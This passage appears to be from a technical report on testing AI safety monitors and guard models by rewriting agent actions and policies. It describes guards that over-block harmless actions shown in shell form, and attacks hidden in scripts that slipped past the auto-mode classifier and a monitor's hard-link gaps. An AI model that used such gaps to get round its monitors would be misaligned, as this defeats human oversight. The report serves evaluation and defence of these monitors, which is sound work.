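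A quick check can first remove faulty rewrites that are not valid commands. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested three such checks on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. The checks for malformed syntax and nonexistent programs caught every such error and rejected no valid commands. The third check compared options with each program's help pages. It caught about 92% of invalid options but also rejected 10% of valid commands, because the software that extracted options from the help pages had missed some real ones. Together the checks took about 2.5 milliseconds per command once the help pages had been processed. They could catch `rm --recursive` on a Mac, where that option does not exist, but they cannot show that two valid commands have the same effect. For example, `rm -r build` and `rm -r src` are both valid but delete different directories.

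### Running both commands in disposable copies

A stronger check is to run the seed command and the follow-up command in separate copies of the same environment, then compare the file changes and network requests. Some differences, such as timestamps and temporary file names, will be accidental. Running the seed command twice, in separate copies, shows which differences to ignore.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of tracing is practical for coding agents. Tether is a monitor that applies fixed rules instead of consulting a language model. It runs each command in a temporary layer on top of the file system, so the command can read the real files but its changes go to a scratch directory. Tether records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system such as opening a file, and a local proxy holds outgoing network requests. Tether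 then translates the record into eleven basic actions, such as read, copy, delete and upload, and makes the changes permanent only if its rules allow them. To check that a rewritten command has the same effect as the original, a tester could compare the records of the two commands and discard both layers.

Sistla and colleagues replayed 1,934 recorded agent sessions in this way. Tether stopped all 344 sessions that contained an attack and wrongly flagged 74 of the 1,590 harmless ones. These error rates may be optimistic, because the researchers refined the rules on benchmark sessions and counted only sessions in which Tether could trace every action. The tracing worked on a large number of realistic commands, which matters more for equivalence checks than the error rates do.

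Testers can also use a trace to check whether a step added to the history is irrelevant. In an example from the paper, an agent uploads `scratch/report.txt`, copies a confidential inventory over that file, and then runs the same upload command again. The first upload is harmless, but the second leaks the inventory. A tester who treated the copy as irrelevant would create an invalid pair. The trace exposes this mistake by showing that the copy writes to the file that the second upload reads.

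For a directional relation that widens an action, the tester instead checks that the wider command's record contains everything in the original command's record.

A tester needs to compare more than file contents. `cp key backup` and `cat key > backup` both create `backup` with the same contents as `key`. If only the owner may read `key`, `cp` normally gives `backup` the same restriction, but with `cat`, the usual default settings let other users on the machine read it. Tether's basic actions would represent both commands as a copy, so the tester would need to compare permissions separately. The comparison should also cover what each command reads and prints, since a command can expose a password without changing any file.

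The result also depends on the starting state. `--force` and `--force-with-lease` will look identical unless the test server holds a colleague's new commit. The tester should therefore run each pair with and without conditions such as a new commit on the server, a symbolic link in place of a directory, or an existing target. The programs' documentation is a good source of such conditions. Matching results in all of these states are strong evidence of equivalence, but not proof.

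Tether can miss some effects. It stops tracing when the main command exits, so it can miss what a background process does later. It does not model database queries, and it can read encrypted web traffic only for services that the researchers imitated. Sistla and colleagues also tested Tether for bugs by carrying out the same file operations through different shell mechanisms and by having a language model try to evade it. They found several gaps, including a failure to track hard links, which give one file a second name. A gap like this could make two commands with different effects look equivalent.

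Building the environment takes most of the effort. A `git push` needs a server to push to, so the tester has to set up a local substitute, and some outside services are hard to imitate. Tracing also slowed the Tether experiments noticeably. But for a simple rule, such as replacing `-f` with `--force` in `git push`, the tester usually needs to run only a few varied seeds in several starting states.

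Running both commands in a disposable copy cannot show whether the monitor receives the same evidence about each. Moving a command into a script leaves its effect unchanged but may hide that effect from the monitor. Sistla and colleagues ran an open-source version of auto mode, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the classifier, on their test sessions. It blocked 315 of the 344 attacks but missed those hidden inside scripts, because the command line did not reveal what the scripts did. So the tester also has to compare the text that the monitor receives for each command.

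### Human certification of policy text

Nobody can run a policy in a sandbox, so checking a reworded policy requires people to read it. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, give the most detailed procedure. They used a language model to reword a six-rule safety policy, and three annotators independently compared each new version with the original on six points:

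- how strong the obligation is (must, should or may)
- which behaviour the rule covers
- which exceptions apply, and when
- who has to justify an action
- which verdict applies when the facts are unclear
- how serious a risk has to be before an action counts as unsafe

The three annotators marked each of the six points as preserved, weakened or broken. They gave an overall judgment only after rating all six, so that their general impression would not influence the individual ratings. A rewrite passed only if all three marked every point as preserved.

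For example, replacing a ban on force-pushes with "Avoid force-pushing to shared branches" fails on the first two points, but an annotator who judged only the general meaning might well accept it.

Of the rewrites meant to keep the meaning, 97% passed the first time. The language model rewrote the other 3%, and the annotators checked again until every version passed.

It is less clear how many bad rewrites the annotators would catch. Weng and colleagues also produced rewrites that were supposed to change the meaning, for example by replacing "must not" with "should avoid". The annotators still marked all six points as preserved in 30% of these. Either the language model often failed to make the intended change or the annotators overlooked it, and the published figures don't show which. A tester can measure the annotators' accuracy directly by mixing in handwritten rewrites with a known change.

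One of the paper's own examples shows how hard it can be to judge whether two rules are equivalent. The original rule forbids sharing "private information without verified authorization", and the supposedly equivalent version forbids disclosing "confidential data without confirmed consent". But if a manager authorised the release of a customer's data without the customer's consent, the first rule would allow it and the second might not.

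Each rewrite needs 18 ratings, six from each of three annotators, and longer policies take more time to read. Testers can save effort by rewording one policy entry at a time, so annotators need to read only that entry and any others that affect it. Testers can then reuse the certified wording in every seed case it applies to. But if the annotators miss a change in meaning, that wording can cause false alarms in all of those cases.

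Annotators can check reworded user requests in a similar way, by comparing what each version authorises.

### Language models as equivalence filters

The easiest way to check commands, requests and policies alike is to have a language model compare the two versions. The tester gives the model both versions and a definition of equivalence, and keeps only the pairs that the model labels equivalent.

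Such a filter may cause a false alarm by accepting an invalid pair or hide a real fault by rejecting a valid one. The second error is harder to notice. Suppose both the filter and the monitor misclassify `git push origin :old-login` as an ordinary push rather than a deletion. The filter would then reject its pairing with `git push origin --delete old-login`, although that pair would have exposed the monitor's error. Using a filter from a different model family makes such shared errors less likely but does not rule them out.

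There is little direct evidence on how well models judge equivalence, but related experiments give mixed results. In their survey, Zheng and colleagues describe an early study in which ChatGPT proposed metamorphic relations for nine systems, and many of its proposals were vague or wrong. In a later study of data centres, autonomous vehicles and automata (simple mathematical models of machines), workflows using reasoning models produced correct follow-up cases more than 99% of the time. Zheng and colleagues recommend having experts review the models' proposals, testing the proposals against specifications and comparing several models' answers.

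A model is probably more useful when it looks for a counterexample than when it answers yes or no. The tester can ask it to describe a situation in which the two commands would have different effects, then recreate that situation in a disposable copy. For `rm -r build` and `rm -r build/`, a good answer would mention symbolic links. Sistla and colleagues verify Tether's rules in a similar way. A language model proposes a proof or a counterexample, and the proof checker Lean verifies it.

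Simple text checks take even less compute than a language model but cannot judge meaning. The public tool from Weng and colleagues lets users skip human certification and check only that a reworded policy has a reasonable length, differs from the original and contains the words needed for a verdict. More than 92% of rewrites of each type passed, including the types designed to change the policy's meaning.

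### Why most alarms can be false

Even a low rate of invalid rewrites can produce many false alarms. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 rewrites and 3% are invalid, the same share that failed the first certification round in the policy study. If the monitor rightly changes its verdict on half of those 30, the test raises 15 false alarms. If the monitor also wrongly changes its verdict on 1% of the other 970, the test finds about 10 true violations. About 60% of the roughly 25 alarms are then false, before counting any flips caused by noise.

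In general, if *i* is the share of invalid rewrites, *c* is the share of those on which the verdict changes, and *v* is the rate of true violations among valid rewrites, then

share of alarms that are false = *ic* / (*ic* + (1 − *i*)*v*)

The table keeps *c* at one half and varies the other two rates.

| Invalid rewrites | True violation rate | False alarms per 1,000 | True violations per 1,000 | Share of alarms that are false |
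|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 15 | 97 | 13% |
| 3% | 1% | 15 | 10 | 61% |
| 3% | 0.1% | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1% | 1% | 5 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 1 | 10 | 9% |

As a monitor improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the reported violations, because true violations become rarer while the invalid rewrites remain. If a monitor makes mistakes on 1% of valid pairs, the tester would have to reduce invalid rewrites to about 0.2% to keep false alarms below a tenth of reported violations. In the language tests that Terragni describes, about 38% of the violations examined by hand were false alarms, even though violations were common. The share could be much higher for a monitor with few real faults.

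A reviewer should read each violation before anyone counts it as a fault. Reading 25 flagged pairs takes far less work than certifying all 1,000 rewrites. The reviewer should decide whether each pair is equivalent before seeing the verdicts, because knowing that the monitor treated the cases differently could influence that decision. Reviewers can start with pairs in which the monitor allowed a plainly dangerous action, since these matter most if they are real faults.

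When a reviewer finds an invalid pair, the tester should look for the fault in the rewrite rule and not just delete the pair. The same rule may have produced other invalid pairs that passed unnoticed because the verdict stayed the same. In the example, 15 of the 975 passing pairs are also invalid. The tester can estimate how common these are by reading a random sample of the passing pairs, though finding none in a sample of 100 would rule out only rates above about 3%.

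Invalid rewrites can also make a better model look worse after an update. Suppose the old version blocked both `--force` and `--force-with-lease`, while the new version correctly allows the second, which is safer. A test based on the false rule that the two commands are equivalent would record a new violation. The tester should exclude that rule's results for both versions before comparing them.

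## What rewriting tests have found in current monitors

The main published experiments tested guard models and the language models that judge agents' behaviour in safety benchmarks, not the complete monitors in Claude Code or Codex. Some separated real faults from noise and faulty rewrites much more carefully than others.

### An old study and its noise

Cho and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with roughly 560,000 tests. The three older models they tested broke a relation 18% of the time on average, and GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%. The rate varied more by task than by model, with 12% for answering questions and 32% for relation extraction (identifying how two things named in a text are connected).

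One of the 36 relations gave the model the same input twice and required the same answer, and 10% of these tests ended in a violation. This 10% is a noise floor, the flip rate when the input is repeated unchanged or altered in a way that should not matter at all, such as by adding trailing whitespace. Subtracting the noise floor from the flip rate under a rewrite gives the excess flip rate, which is the part the rewrite may have caused. Changing the tense of a text or switching between singular and plural also produced violations 10% of the time, so those rewrites had no visible effect beyond the noise floor.

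The subtraction is rough because relation extraction, the most error-prone task, made up a larger share of the unchanged inputs, but much of the 18% may still be ordinary randomness. False alarms add to the uncertainty. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), which describes the software behind the study, reports that the share of false alarms ranges from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The 18% average is therefore a poor guide to how often today's monitors fail.

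### One action as a tool call, Python or a shell command

ToolRosetta, published in October 2026, is much closer to action monitoring. Demirkiran and Ernstberger took single agent steps from TS-Bench, a labelled collection. Their main test used 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, a hijacking benchmark, and 718 from AgentHarm, where the user asks for something harmful. They rewrote each proposed tool call as Python and as a shell command.

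Five of the guards were small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, that their developers had trained to judge agents. The rest were general-purpose language models prompted to rate the user's request, any outside attack and the action itself. The paper's total of eleven guards includes Gemini 3.8 Flash twice, the second time without the user's request.

In one control, adding a single space after the action flipped 0% to 4.1% of the AgentDojo verdicts, depending on the guard. In the other, adding a Python tool's description without changing the action raised the share of dangerous steps that Llama 4 Maverick blocked by 3.7 percentage points.

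The table shows what the shell form did on AgentDojo, which has 868 harmless steps and 352 dangerous ones.

| Guard | False-positive rate, original form | Change under shell form, in points | Harmless steps newly blocked | Dangerous steps newly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 | 411 | 3 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 | 259 | 0 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 | 268 | 0 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 | 196 | 3 |
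| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 | 30 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +1.5 | 36 | 9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 34% | +1.2 | 31 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Almost all of the new errors were over-blocking. Together, the four guards at the top of the table newly blocked harmless steps 1,134 times and newly allowed dangerous ones 6 times. An attacker would gain little by switching to the shell form, but a developer would find the monitor much harder to work with. TS-Guard's false-positive rate rose from 7.8% to 29%. Under auto mode's launch rules, three refusals in a row handed control back to a person. If errors were independent, a monitor with a 29% false-positive rate would refuse three in a row about once every 56 harmless actions, compared with about once every 2,300 at 7.8%.

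TS-Guard also caught more of the dangerous steps, about 95% instead of 88%, so part of the change was a general increase in strictness. Demirkiran and Ernstberger conclude that the guard also lost some of its ability to tell dangerous steps from harmless ones, because its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of dangerous steps blocked and the share of harmless steps allowed) fell from 0.903 to 0.829. However, a guard can lose balanced accuracy just by becoming too strict. If the danger scores follow normal distributions, as in the earlier calculation for model updates, extra strictness alone would have raised the false-positive rate to only about 17%. It rose to 29%, which suggests that the guard did become worse at telling the steps apart.

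Safiron's result is more extreme but less informative, because it was a weak guard to begin with. With the original tool calls, it blocked 31% of dangerous steps and 16% of harmless ones. With shell commands, it blocked about 66% and 63%, so its verdicts barely depended on whether a step was dangerous. Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent normally judge plans or whole sessions, and the researchers had to adapt them to judge single steps. Their results show that the verdicts were unstable in this set-up, but are weaker evidence of how the guards perform in the role their developers intended.

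The better comparison is between TS-Guard and StepGuard, because both judge single steps and both learned from tool calls in the original format. TS-Guard changed greatly, while StepGuard hardly changed. StepGuard's training data included pairs of different actions in the same context, which may have taught it to judge an action by what it does. Demirkiran and Ernstberger don't claim that this explains the difference, and five guards are too few to establish an explanation. Size is an unlikely explanation, since StepGuard and AgentDoG both have 4 billion parameters.

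TS-Guard's false-positive rate also rose outside AgentDojo, by 12.6 points on AgentHarm and by 37.8 points on Agent Security Bench, its home benchmark. The Python form had a smaller effect, adding 5.3 points on AgentDojo. A guard can evidently do well on a benchmark and still depend on how the benchmark formats actions.

### How far the result reaches

The general-purpose models were much steadier. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed no verdicts on AgentDojo under either form. Across both benchmarks, the largest change in error rate for Gemini or Claude Sonnet 5 was a rise of 3.4 percentage points in Gemini's false positive rate on AgentHarm. But the steady models were not always accurate. Qwen 3.8 27B blocked about a third of the harmless AgentDojo steps whichever way the agent wrote them.

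Nemotron 3.5 Lightning moved in the opposite direction to the specialised guards on AgentHarm. The paper describes it as becoming more permissive, meaning that its false positives fell by 5.8 points. The share of dangerous steps it blocked was slightly higher in the shell form, but this was not a clear change.

Sonnet 5 is the most relevant of these models because Claude Code uses it by default for its own classifier requests. After rewriting, it allowed one of the roughly 348 dangerous steps it had previously blocked. With 95% confidence, the loss is at most about 1.4%, or somewhat higher once we allow for steps that come from the same session. This is good evidence that Sonnet 5 can recognise the same action in different forms, but weaker evidence about auto mode, which uses a different prompt, reviews coding work and gives most actions only a one-token check.

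The commands in ToolRosetta were also artificial, so a guard could not have learned what a program such as `reserve-hotel` does. Real coding agents mostly use familiar commands such as `git push`, which a specialised guard may handle better. But real commands can also contain variables, pipes and scripts, which are harder to interpret than a program name followed by its arguments. The experiment tried only one style for each form.

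The control for the shell form also has a gap. It added the description of a Python tool, so it cannot separate the effect of rewriting the action from the effect of mentioning a shell. A guard might be more likely to flag anything that runs in a shell, since a shell can do more damage than a hotel-booking tool. This would still cause errors on these harmless steps, but it would need a different fix from a failure to interpret the command.

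For these rewrites, a parser of about forty lines can restore the original verdict by turning the Python or shell text back into the original tool call before the guard reads it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say this would not work for arbitrary code. A program that downloads a file, edits it and runs the result has no single tool call to recover.

Restating each call as an English sentence had the smallest effect. None of the seven guards that could read the sentences, counting both runs of Gemini, had an excess flip rate above 3 points. The other four could not accept the sentences because their software requires a tool name and a set of arguments. A monitor that receives an unexpected format may therefore fail before its model classifies the call.

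### What the agent's explanation contributes

In the original TS-Bench steps, the agent gives a short rationale before each action. Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the rationale and left the action unchanged. If the guard's verdict changes after this edit, that shows how much the guard relies on the agent's description of its own behaviour, though the change is not necessarily a fault.

Guards relied on the rationale in different ways. Without it, Sonnet 5's false-positive rate on AgentDojo fell by 3.2 points, and the model allowed only one dangerous step that it had previously caught. Demirkiran and Ernstberger attribute the improvement to removing rationales that repeated the hostile instruction and apparently made some harmless steps look suspicious. This result fits Anthropic's decision to keep agent prose out of auto mode's classifier.

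Removing the same text made other guards stricter. False positives rose by 3.6 points for Llama, 5.0 for Nemotron and 11.9 for AgentDoG. Llama also allowed 26 dangerous steps that it had previously blocked, but it blocked about as many that it had previously allowed, so its overall detection rate hardly changed. For StepGuard, removing the rationale made no difference beyond noise on AgentDojo.

The second run of Gemini left out the user's request to test where the model finds evidence of intent. In that run, also removing the rationale reduced the share of dangerous steps caught on AgentHarm by 4.4 points. When Gemini had the request, removing the rationale did not reduce detection. This suggests that Gemini can infer the agent's purpose from either source and has trouble only when both are missing.

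The size of that effect is doubtful. The paper lists 11 newly missed steps, and 11 of AgentHarm's 512 dangerous steps would be a loss of about 2 points at most. The confidence interval is also wide, from 0.9 to 8.4 points, and the test covers one model. Still, the result suggests a risk for a monitor such as Auto-review, which receives the agent's visible messages. If a new agent model explains its actions less, or in a different style, the monitor's error rates could change even though nobody has updated the monitor.

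### The same policy in other words

Weng and colleagues rewrote the policy and kept the agent's behaviour the same. Their judges read the record of a full session and a six-rule safety policy, then answered "safe" or "unsafe". Judging a full session differs from reviewing one action before it runs, but both tasks require the judge to apply written rules in much the same way.

The study tests three principles. Rewording a policy without changing its meaning should not change the verdict (an invariance relation). Making the policy more lenient should change verdicts only from "unsafe" to "safe" (a directional relation). Any instability that remains should occur mainly in ambiguous cases, where people also disagree.

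For the first principle, the researchers made three kinds of equivalent rewrite, by changing the sentence structure, substituting synonyms, or moving exceptions to the front of the policy. They measured noise by running the original prompt three times at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. The middle columns of the table give excess flip rates, so a negative number means the rewrite caused fewer flips than repeating the prompt did.

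| Judge | Noise floor | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | All three | Verdicts flipped from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
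| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Correcting for noise changes the ranking of the judges. GPT-5.4-mini flipped 7% to 9% of its verdicts under each kind of equivalent rewrite, which would rank it among the least stable judges without the correction, but it flipped nearly as many when the text was unchanged. Haiku had almost no noise, so nearly all of its flips came from the changes in wording.

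Moving exceptions affected DeepSeek more than any other judge, flipping 9.1% of its verdicts beyond noise. With 200 cases, the 95% interval runs from 3.2% to 14.6%, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. In one case, an agent republished copyrighted public-health material, which human labellers considered safe under both a strict and a lenient standard. Given the original policy, DeepSeek also judged it safe in all three runs, and it did so again when only the sentence structure changed. When the researchers substituted synonyms or moved the exception, it answered "unsafe", giving as its reason that the agent had not verified its authorisation. Moving the exception may have drawn attention to authorisation. Auto mode's template has separate places for prohibitions and exceptions, so the arrangement of its policy is worth testing along with the wording.

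All five judges followed the second principle. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed a total of 515 verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe" and only one from "safe" to "unsafe", so the verdicts clearly depended on the policy.

The meaningful change in policy flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, while the equivalent rewrites flipped at most 10.4% beyond noise, and usually far fewer. The meaningful change had about nine times the effect of the average equivalent rewrite for Haiku, and about twenty times for DeepSeek. The two policies were far apart, since one told the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt and the other to lean towards "safe". Still, these results make it hard to accept one of Weng and colleagues' main claims, that the judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength". The data support the more modest conclusion that these judges respond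 to the content of a policy, and some also respond a little to its wording.

### Flips on clear cases

The figures for the third principle are even easier to misread. Weng and colleagues call a flip unreasonable if the case is unambiguous and the rewrite is equivalent. Among the four smaller judges, 18% to 43% of flips were unreasonable. GPT-5.6-sol had no excess flips, yet 31% of its flips were unreasonable, which Weng and colleagues take as evidence that a more capable model does not solve the problem.

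The 31% is a share of GPT-5.6-sol's flips and is not corrected for noise. For GPT-5.6-sol, about two-thirds of the cases with ambiguity labels were clear, and three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent, so about 40% of entirely random flips would count as unreasonable (2/3 × 3/5). For the other judges, the observed shares were 31% for Haiku (about 40% expected from chance), 43% for DeepSeek (about 40%), 29% for Gemini (about 45%) and 18% for GPT-5.4-mini (about 30%). Only DeepSeek's share was above the level expected from chance, and only slightly.

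GPT-5.6-sol's verdict changed in about 6% of comparisons between identical runs. A user who receives an "unsafe" verdict on a clear case may get the opposite verdict by asking again. Rewording the policy doesn't make this inconsistency worse, so improving the wording is unlikely to fix it.

The excess flip rate measured only on clear cases is better evidence because it accounts for noise. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Haiku, 3.7% for DeepSeek and about 6.5% for Gemini. All four rates were statistically significant, though the interval for GPT-5.4-mini starts at 0.2%. The wording of a policy can therefore change verdicts even on clear cases, at least with small judges.

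Gemini 3 Flash also gave some replies that the researchers could not extract a verdict from. In cases where the original prompt gave usable verdicts, 153 of its 735 replies to the equivalent rewrites were malformed in this way. The 7.6% in the table excludes these replies, and counting them all as flips would raise it to 26.6%. The software around an action monitor still has to allow or block the action when it can't read the reply, so a tester should record which it does.

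Irrelevant additions to the policy mostly made the judges stricter. With version numbers and review notes inserted, 35 verdicts across the four smaller judges changed from "safe" to "unsafe" and 8 changed the other way. These counts include noise, and DeepSeek's overall flip rate was no higher than its noise floor. The imbalance suggests that official-looking text can make a policy seem more severe.

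A second policy, with a different structure, reversed the ranking of the judges. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest pooled excess flip rate of the four smaller judges under the first policy, at 1.1%, and the highest under the second, at 6.1%. Haiku's rate fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. A model that is stable in a published table may therefore not be stable under a team's own rules.

### Paraphrased answers and six guard models

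In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) reported earlier and more alarming figures. They tested six open guard models that score a chatbot's answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with 0.5 as the cutoff. For each answer they generated a set of paraphrases and recorded a flip if at least one paraphrase fell on the other side of the cutoff. These results are from before they trained the models to be more consistent. The first three columns of figures cover ordinary paraphrases, and the last covers rewrites in unusual styles, such as legal language and pirate talk.

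| Guard model | Scored unsafe (up to 0.25) | In between | Scored safe (0.75 or more) | Scored safe, unusual styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3, 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% | 6% |
| LLaMA Guard 3, 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% | 13% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% | 19% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% | 49% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% | 10% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% | 12% |

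At first sight, paraphrasing mostly shifts these guards' ratings in the more dangerous direction, from unsafe to safe. Between 36% and 75% of the answers they confidently rated unsafe were rated safe in at least one paraphrase, while fewer than 1% of the confidently safe answers became unsafe.

The first group was probably very small. Pinneri and Louizos do not give the number of answers in each group, but possible sizes can be inferred from the percentages. When they divide the answers at 0.5 instead, 79.49% of those that the smaller LLaMA Guard rated unsafe flipped, which requires at least 39 answers (31 of 39). For the larger LLaMA Guard, 59.09% fits 13 out of 22. The true groups could be multiples of these sizes. For the smaller Granite model, the 36% in the table fits 5 out of 14, which would give a 95% interval from 16% to 61%.

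The safe group must have been far larger, since a rate of 0.06% requires at least about 1,500 answers. A flip rate of 1% among 1,500 answers would be 15 flips, about as many as 59% of 22. So although the percentages differ greatly, similar numbers of answers may have flipped in each direction. A selection effect may also contribute to the difference. If nearly all the answers are harmless, some of the few scored as unsafe are there only because of an odd phrase, and almost any paraphrase will return them to "safe".

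The paraphrases are a more serious weakness. One small model, Qwen 1.5 with 4 billion parameters, wrote the original answers, paraphrased them and checked its own paraphrases. Pinneri and Louizos tested it as a checker on a standard set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. Of the pairs it classified as equivalent, only 64% met their threshold for similar meaning. They report a precision of over 90% in their main text, but with the same similarity threshold, the model reached that level only when they kept just its most confident answers. It then recognised fewer than 7% of the equivalent pairs.

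Deliberate paraphrases are probably better than the pairs in that test. But one invalid paraphrase is enough to record a flip, so the chance of a false flip rises with the number of paraphrases. If 10% of paraphrases were invalid and each answer had ten paraphrases, about 65% of the sets would contain at least one invalid paraphrase.

Some of the paper's example rewrites look invalid. One changes "Don't let anyone in" to "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the safety score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. This rewrite narrows the ban from everyone to people without permission. Another changes a formal statement that people must return to their national jurisdictions to "They should go back to their own country", and the score falls from 0.50 to 0.02. The new wording is a familiar insult, so a different score is reasonable.

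A smaller set of refusals and expressions of agreement, which people wrote and checked, gives firmer evidence. LLaMA Guard 3 8B gave "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" an average safety score of 0.98 across the prompts it was paired with. But for at least one prompt, this refusal scored 0.96 lower than a longer one, which puts its score close to zero. The model can therefore occasionally rate a plain refusal as unsafe, though the high average means such failures were rare.

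Verdicts on harmless text also changed under rewrites in unusual styles, with 6% to 49% of the confidently safe answers labeled "unsafe" in at least one version. Coding agents rarely write in styles such as pirate speech, and the same doubts about faulty paraphrases apply. But as with the shell commands in ToolRosetta, an unfamiliar form often led to unnecessary blocking.

### One version of each guard

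The evidence of fragility is strongest for small and specialised guards. The clearest failures, in ToolRosetta, were harmless actions wrongly blocked. The paraphrase study gives some reason to worry that guards also miss dangers, but its method is too weak to show how often. Large general-purpose models handled rewritten actions and policies well, although GPT-5.6-sol often gave different verdicts on the same input.

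None of the experiments set out to compare two successive versions of the same guard. Weng and colleagues came closest by accident when they later reran their four smaller judges under the same model names. Gemini 3 Flash's pooled excess flip rate had fallen from 7.6% to 3.2%, and its noise floor had risen from 1.1% to 4.8%. For Haiku, moving from the strict policy to the lenient one now flipped 48 of 200 verdicts instead of 64, a larger change than expected given its low noise. The comparison shows that such measurements go out of date, but the cause is unknown. The researchers warn that the companies may have changed the models in the meantime, which nobody outside those companies can confirm.

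A new model may also fail on different cases from the old one. Weng and colleagues compared the cases on which any two judges flipped, and the overlap was always below 20% of either set. Those judges came from different companies, and successive models from one company may overlap more. Still, a team that keeps only the cases on which the old model broke a relation could easily miss the new model's faults.

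Comparing TS-Guard and StepGuard suggests that an update could change how a guard handles rewritten inputs while barely changing its balanced accuracy on the originals. They are separate guards of different sizes, but they come from the same research group, and StepGuard is newer. On the original AgentHarm steps, TS-Guard's balanced accuracy was 0.752 and StepGuard's was 0.754, although TS-Guard blocked more of both harmful and harmless steps. When the same actions were written as shell commands, TS-Guard's false-positive rate rose by 12.6 points and StepGuard's did not rise.

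## Comparing the old and new versions

To find out whether an update made a monitor worse on rewritten cases, the tester runs the same seeds and follow-ups through M_old and M_new, counts each version's violations, and checks whether the difference is larger than noise would produce.

### Keeping everything but the model the same

The comparison isolates the effect of changing the model only if both runs use the same prompt, policy, sampling settings and parser (the program that extracts a verdict from the model's reply). The tester can check the inputs by saving the exact text sent to each model and comparing the copies. Running both versions at the time of the comparison is also better than reusing the old version's verdicts from the last release, because a company may alter a hosted model in the meantime.

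Weng and colleagues propose a standard record for such tests, called a Judge Card, which lists the model snapshot, the date, the number of repeated runs, the parsing rule and whether the provider forces replies into a fixed format. Their own set-up allowed up to two retries after an unreadable reply. Testers who allow retries should count them, since retries can hide frequent formatting errors.

The test should use the same sampling settings as the monitor in production. A lower temperature may make verdicts more repeatable, but the test would then measure a different configuration from the one in use. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model evaluations, advises against adjusting the temperature to reduce variance.

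Whether a model reasons before answering can also affect how much its behaviour appears to change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice that was partly harmful. With reasoning on, a model whose training data was three-quarters harmful behaved much like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately, so ordinary updates may not follow the same pattern. But auto mode's first stage gives its verdict without reasoning, so the tester should record both stages' verdicts and compare each stage across versions.

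An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows why parsing failures should be logged. Pairs of judges debated before giving a final verdict, and the debate appeared to raise accuracy by up to 32 percentage points. But the software counted any first reply it couldn't parse as a vote for answer A and didn't record how often this happened, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

Unreadable replies can also distort a monitor's results. If the surrounding software blocks an action whenever it can't read the reply, a new model that makes more formatting errors will look stricter. If the software allows the action, the new model will look more lenient. The tester should save the raw reply, the parsed verdict and the final decision. The results should then be calculated twice, once for cases where both versions gave readable replies and once with the decisions the product would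 make.

### Measuring each version's noise floor

To measure the noise floor, the tester runs every seed three times unchanged, which gives three pairs of verdicts per seed. The noise floor is the share of pairs that disagree, averaged over all seeds. If a monitor blocks an action with probability *q*, two runs disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). For an action that the monitor blocks 90% of the time, two runs therefore disagree 18% of the time.

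A placebo, such as the trailing whitespace in ToolRosetta, provides a second estimate of the noise. It works even if replies are cached, which would make exact repeats look noiseless. Demirkiran and Ernstberger fixed their cases and noise floors before running any rewrites, so they could not adjust the floor to suit the results. For the two noisiest hosted models, GLM 5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, they published only the noise floors.

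The tester calculates each version's excess flip rate by subtracting its noise floor from its flip rate. This is fair only if the tester measures both rates the same way. Weng and colleagues use the majority verdict from three original runs as the reference for each case, which is steadier than a single run. For the action that the monitor blocks 90% of the time, a new run disagrees with the majority of three in about 12% of comparisons, compared with 18% for two single runs. Subtracting 18 points from a flip rate measured against the majority would hide up to six points of real effect. This may be one reason why GPT-5.6-sol's average excess flip rate came out slightly below zero. Comparing single runs with single runs avoids the problem.

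Three repeats are enough for an average over hundreds of cases. When Weng and colleagues doubled the number to six, their noise floors moved by at most 0.4 points. Judging whether a single case is unstable takes more repeats. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which ran each question 50 times, reports diminishing benefit from combining more than about 20 runs.

Running a monitor repeatedly measures its noise but does little to correct its mistakes, because a model tends to make the same mistake each time. Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors in repeated votes. Taking the majority of five votes raised their smallest judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Having the monitor vote several times is therefore unlikely to fix a broken relation.

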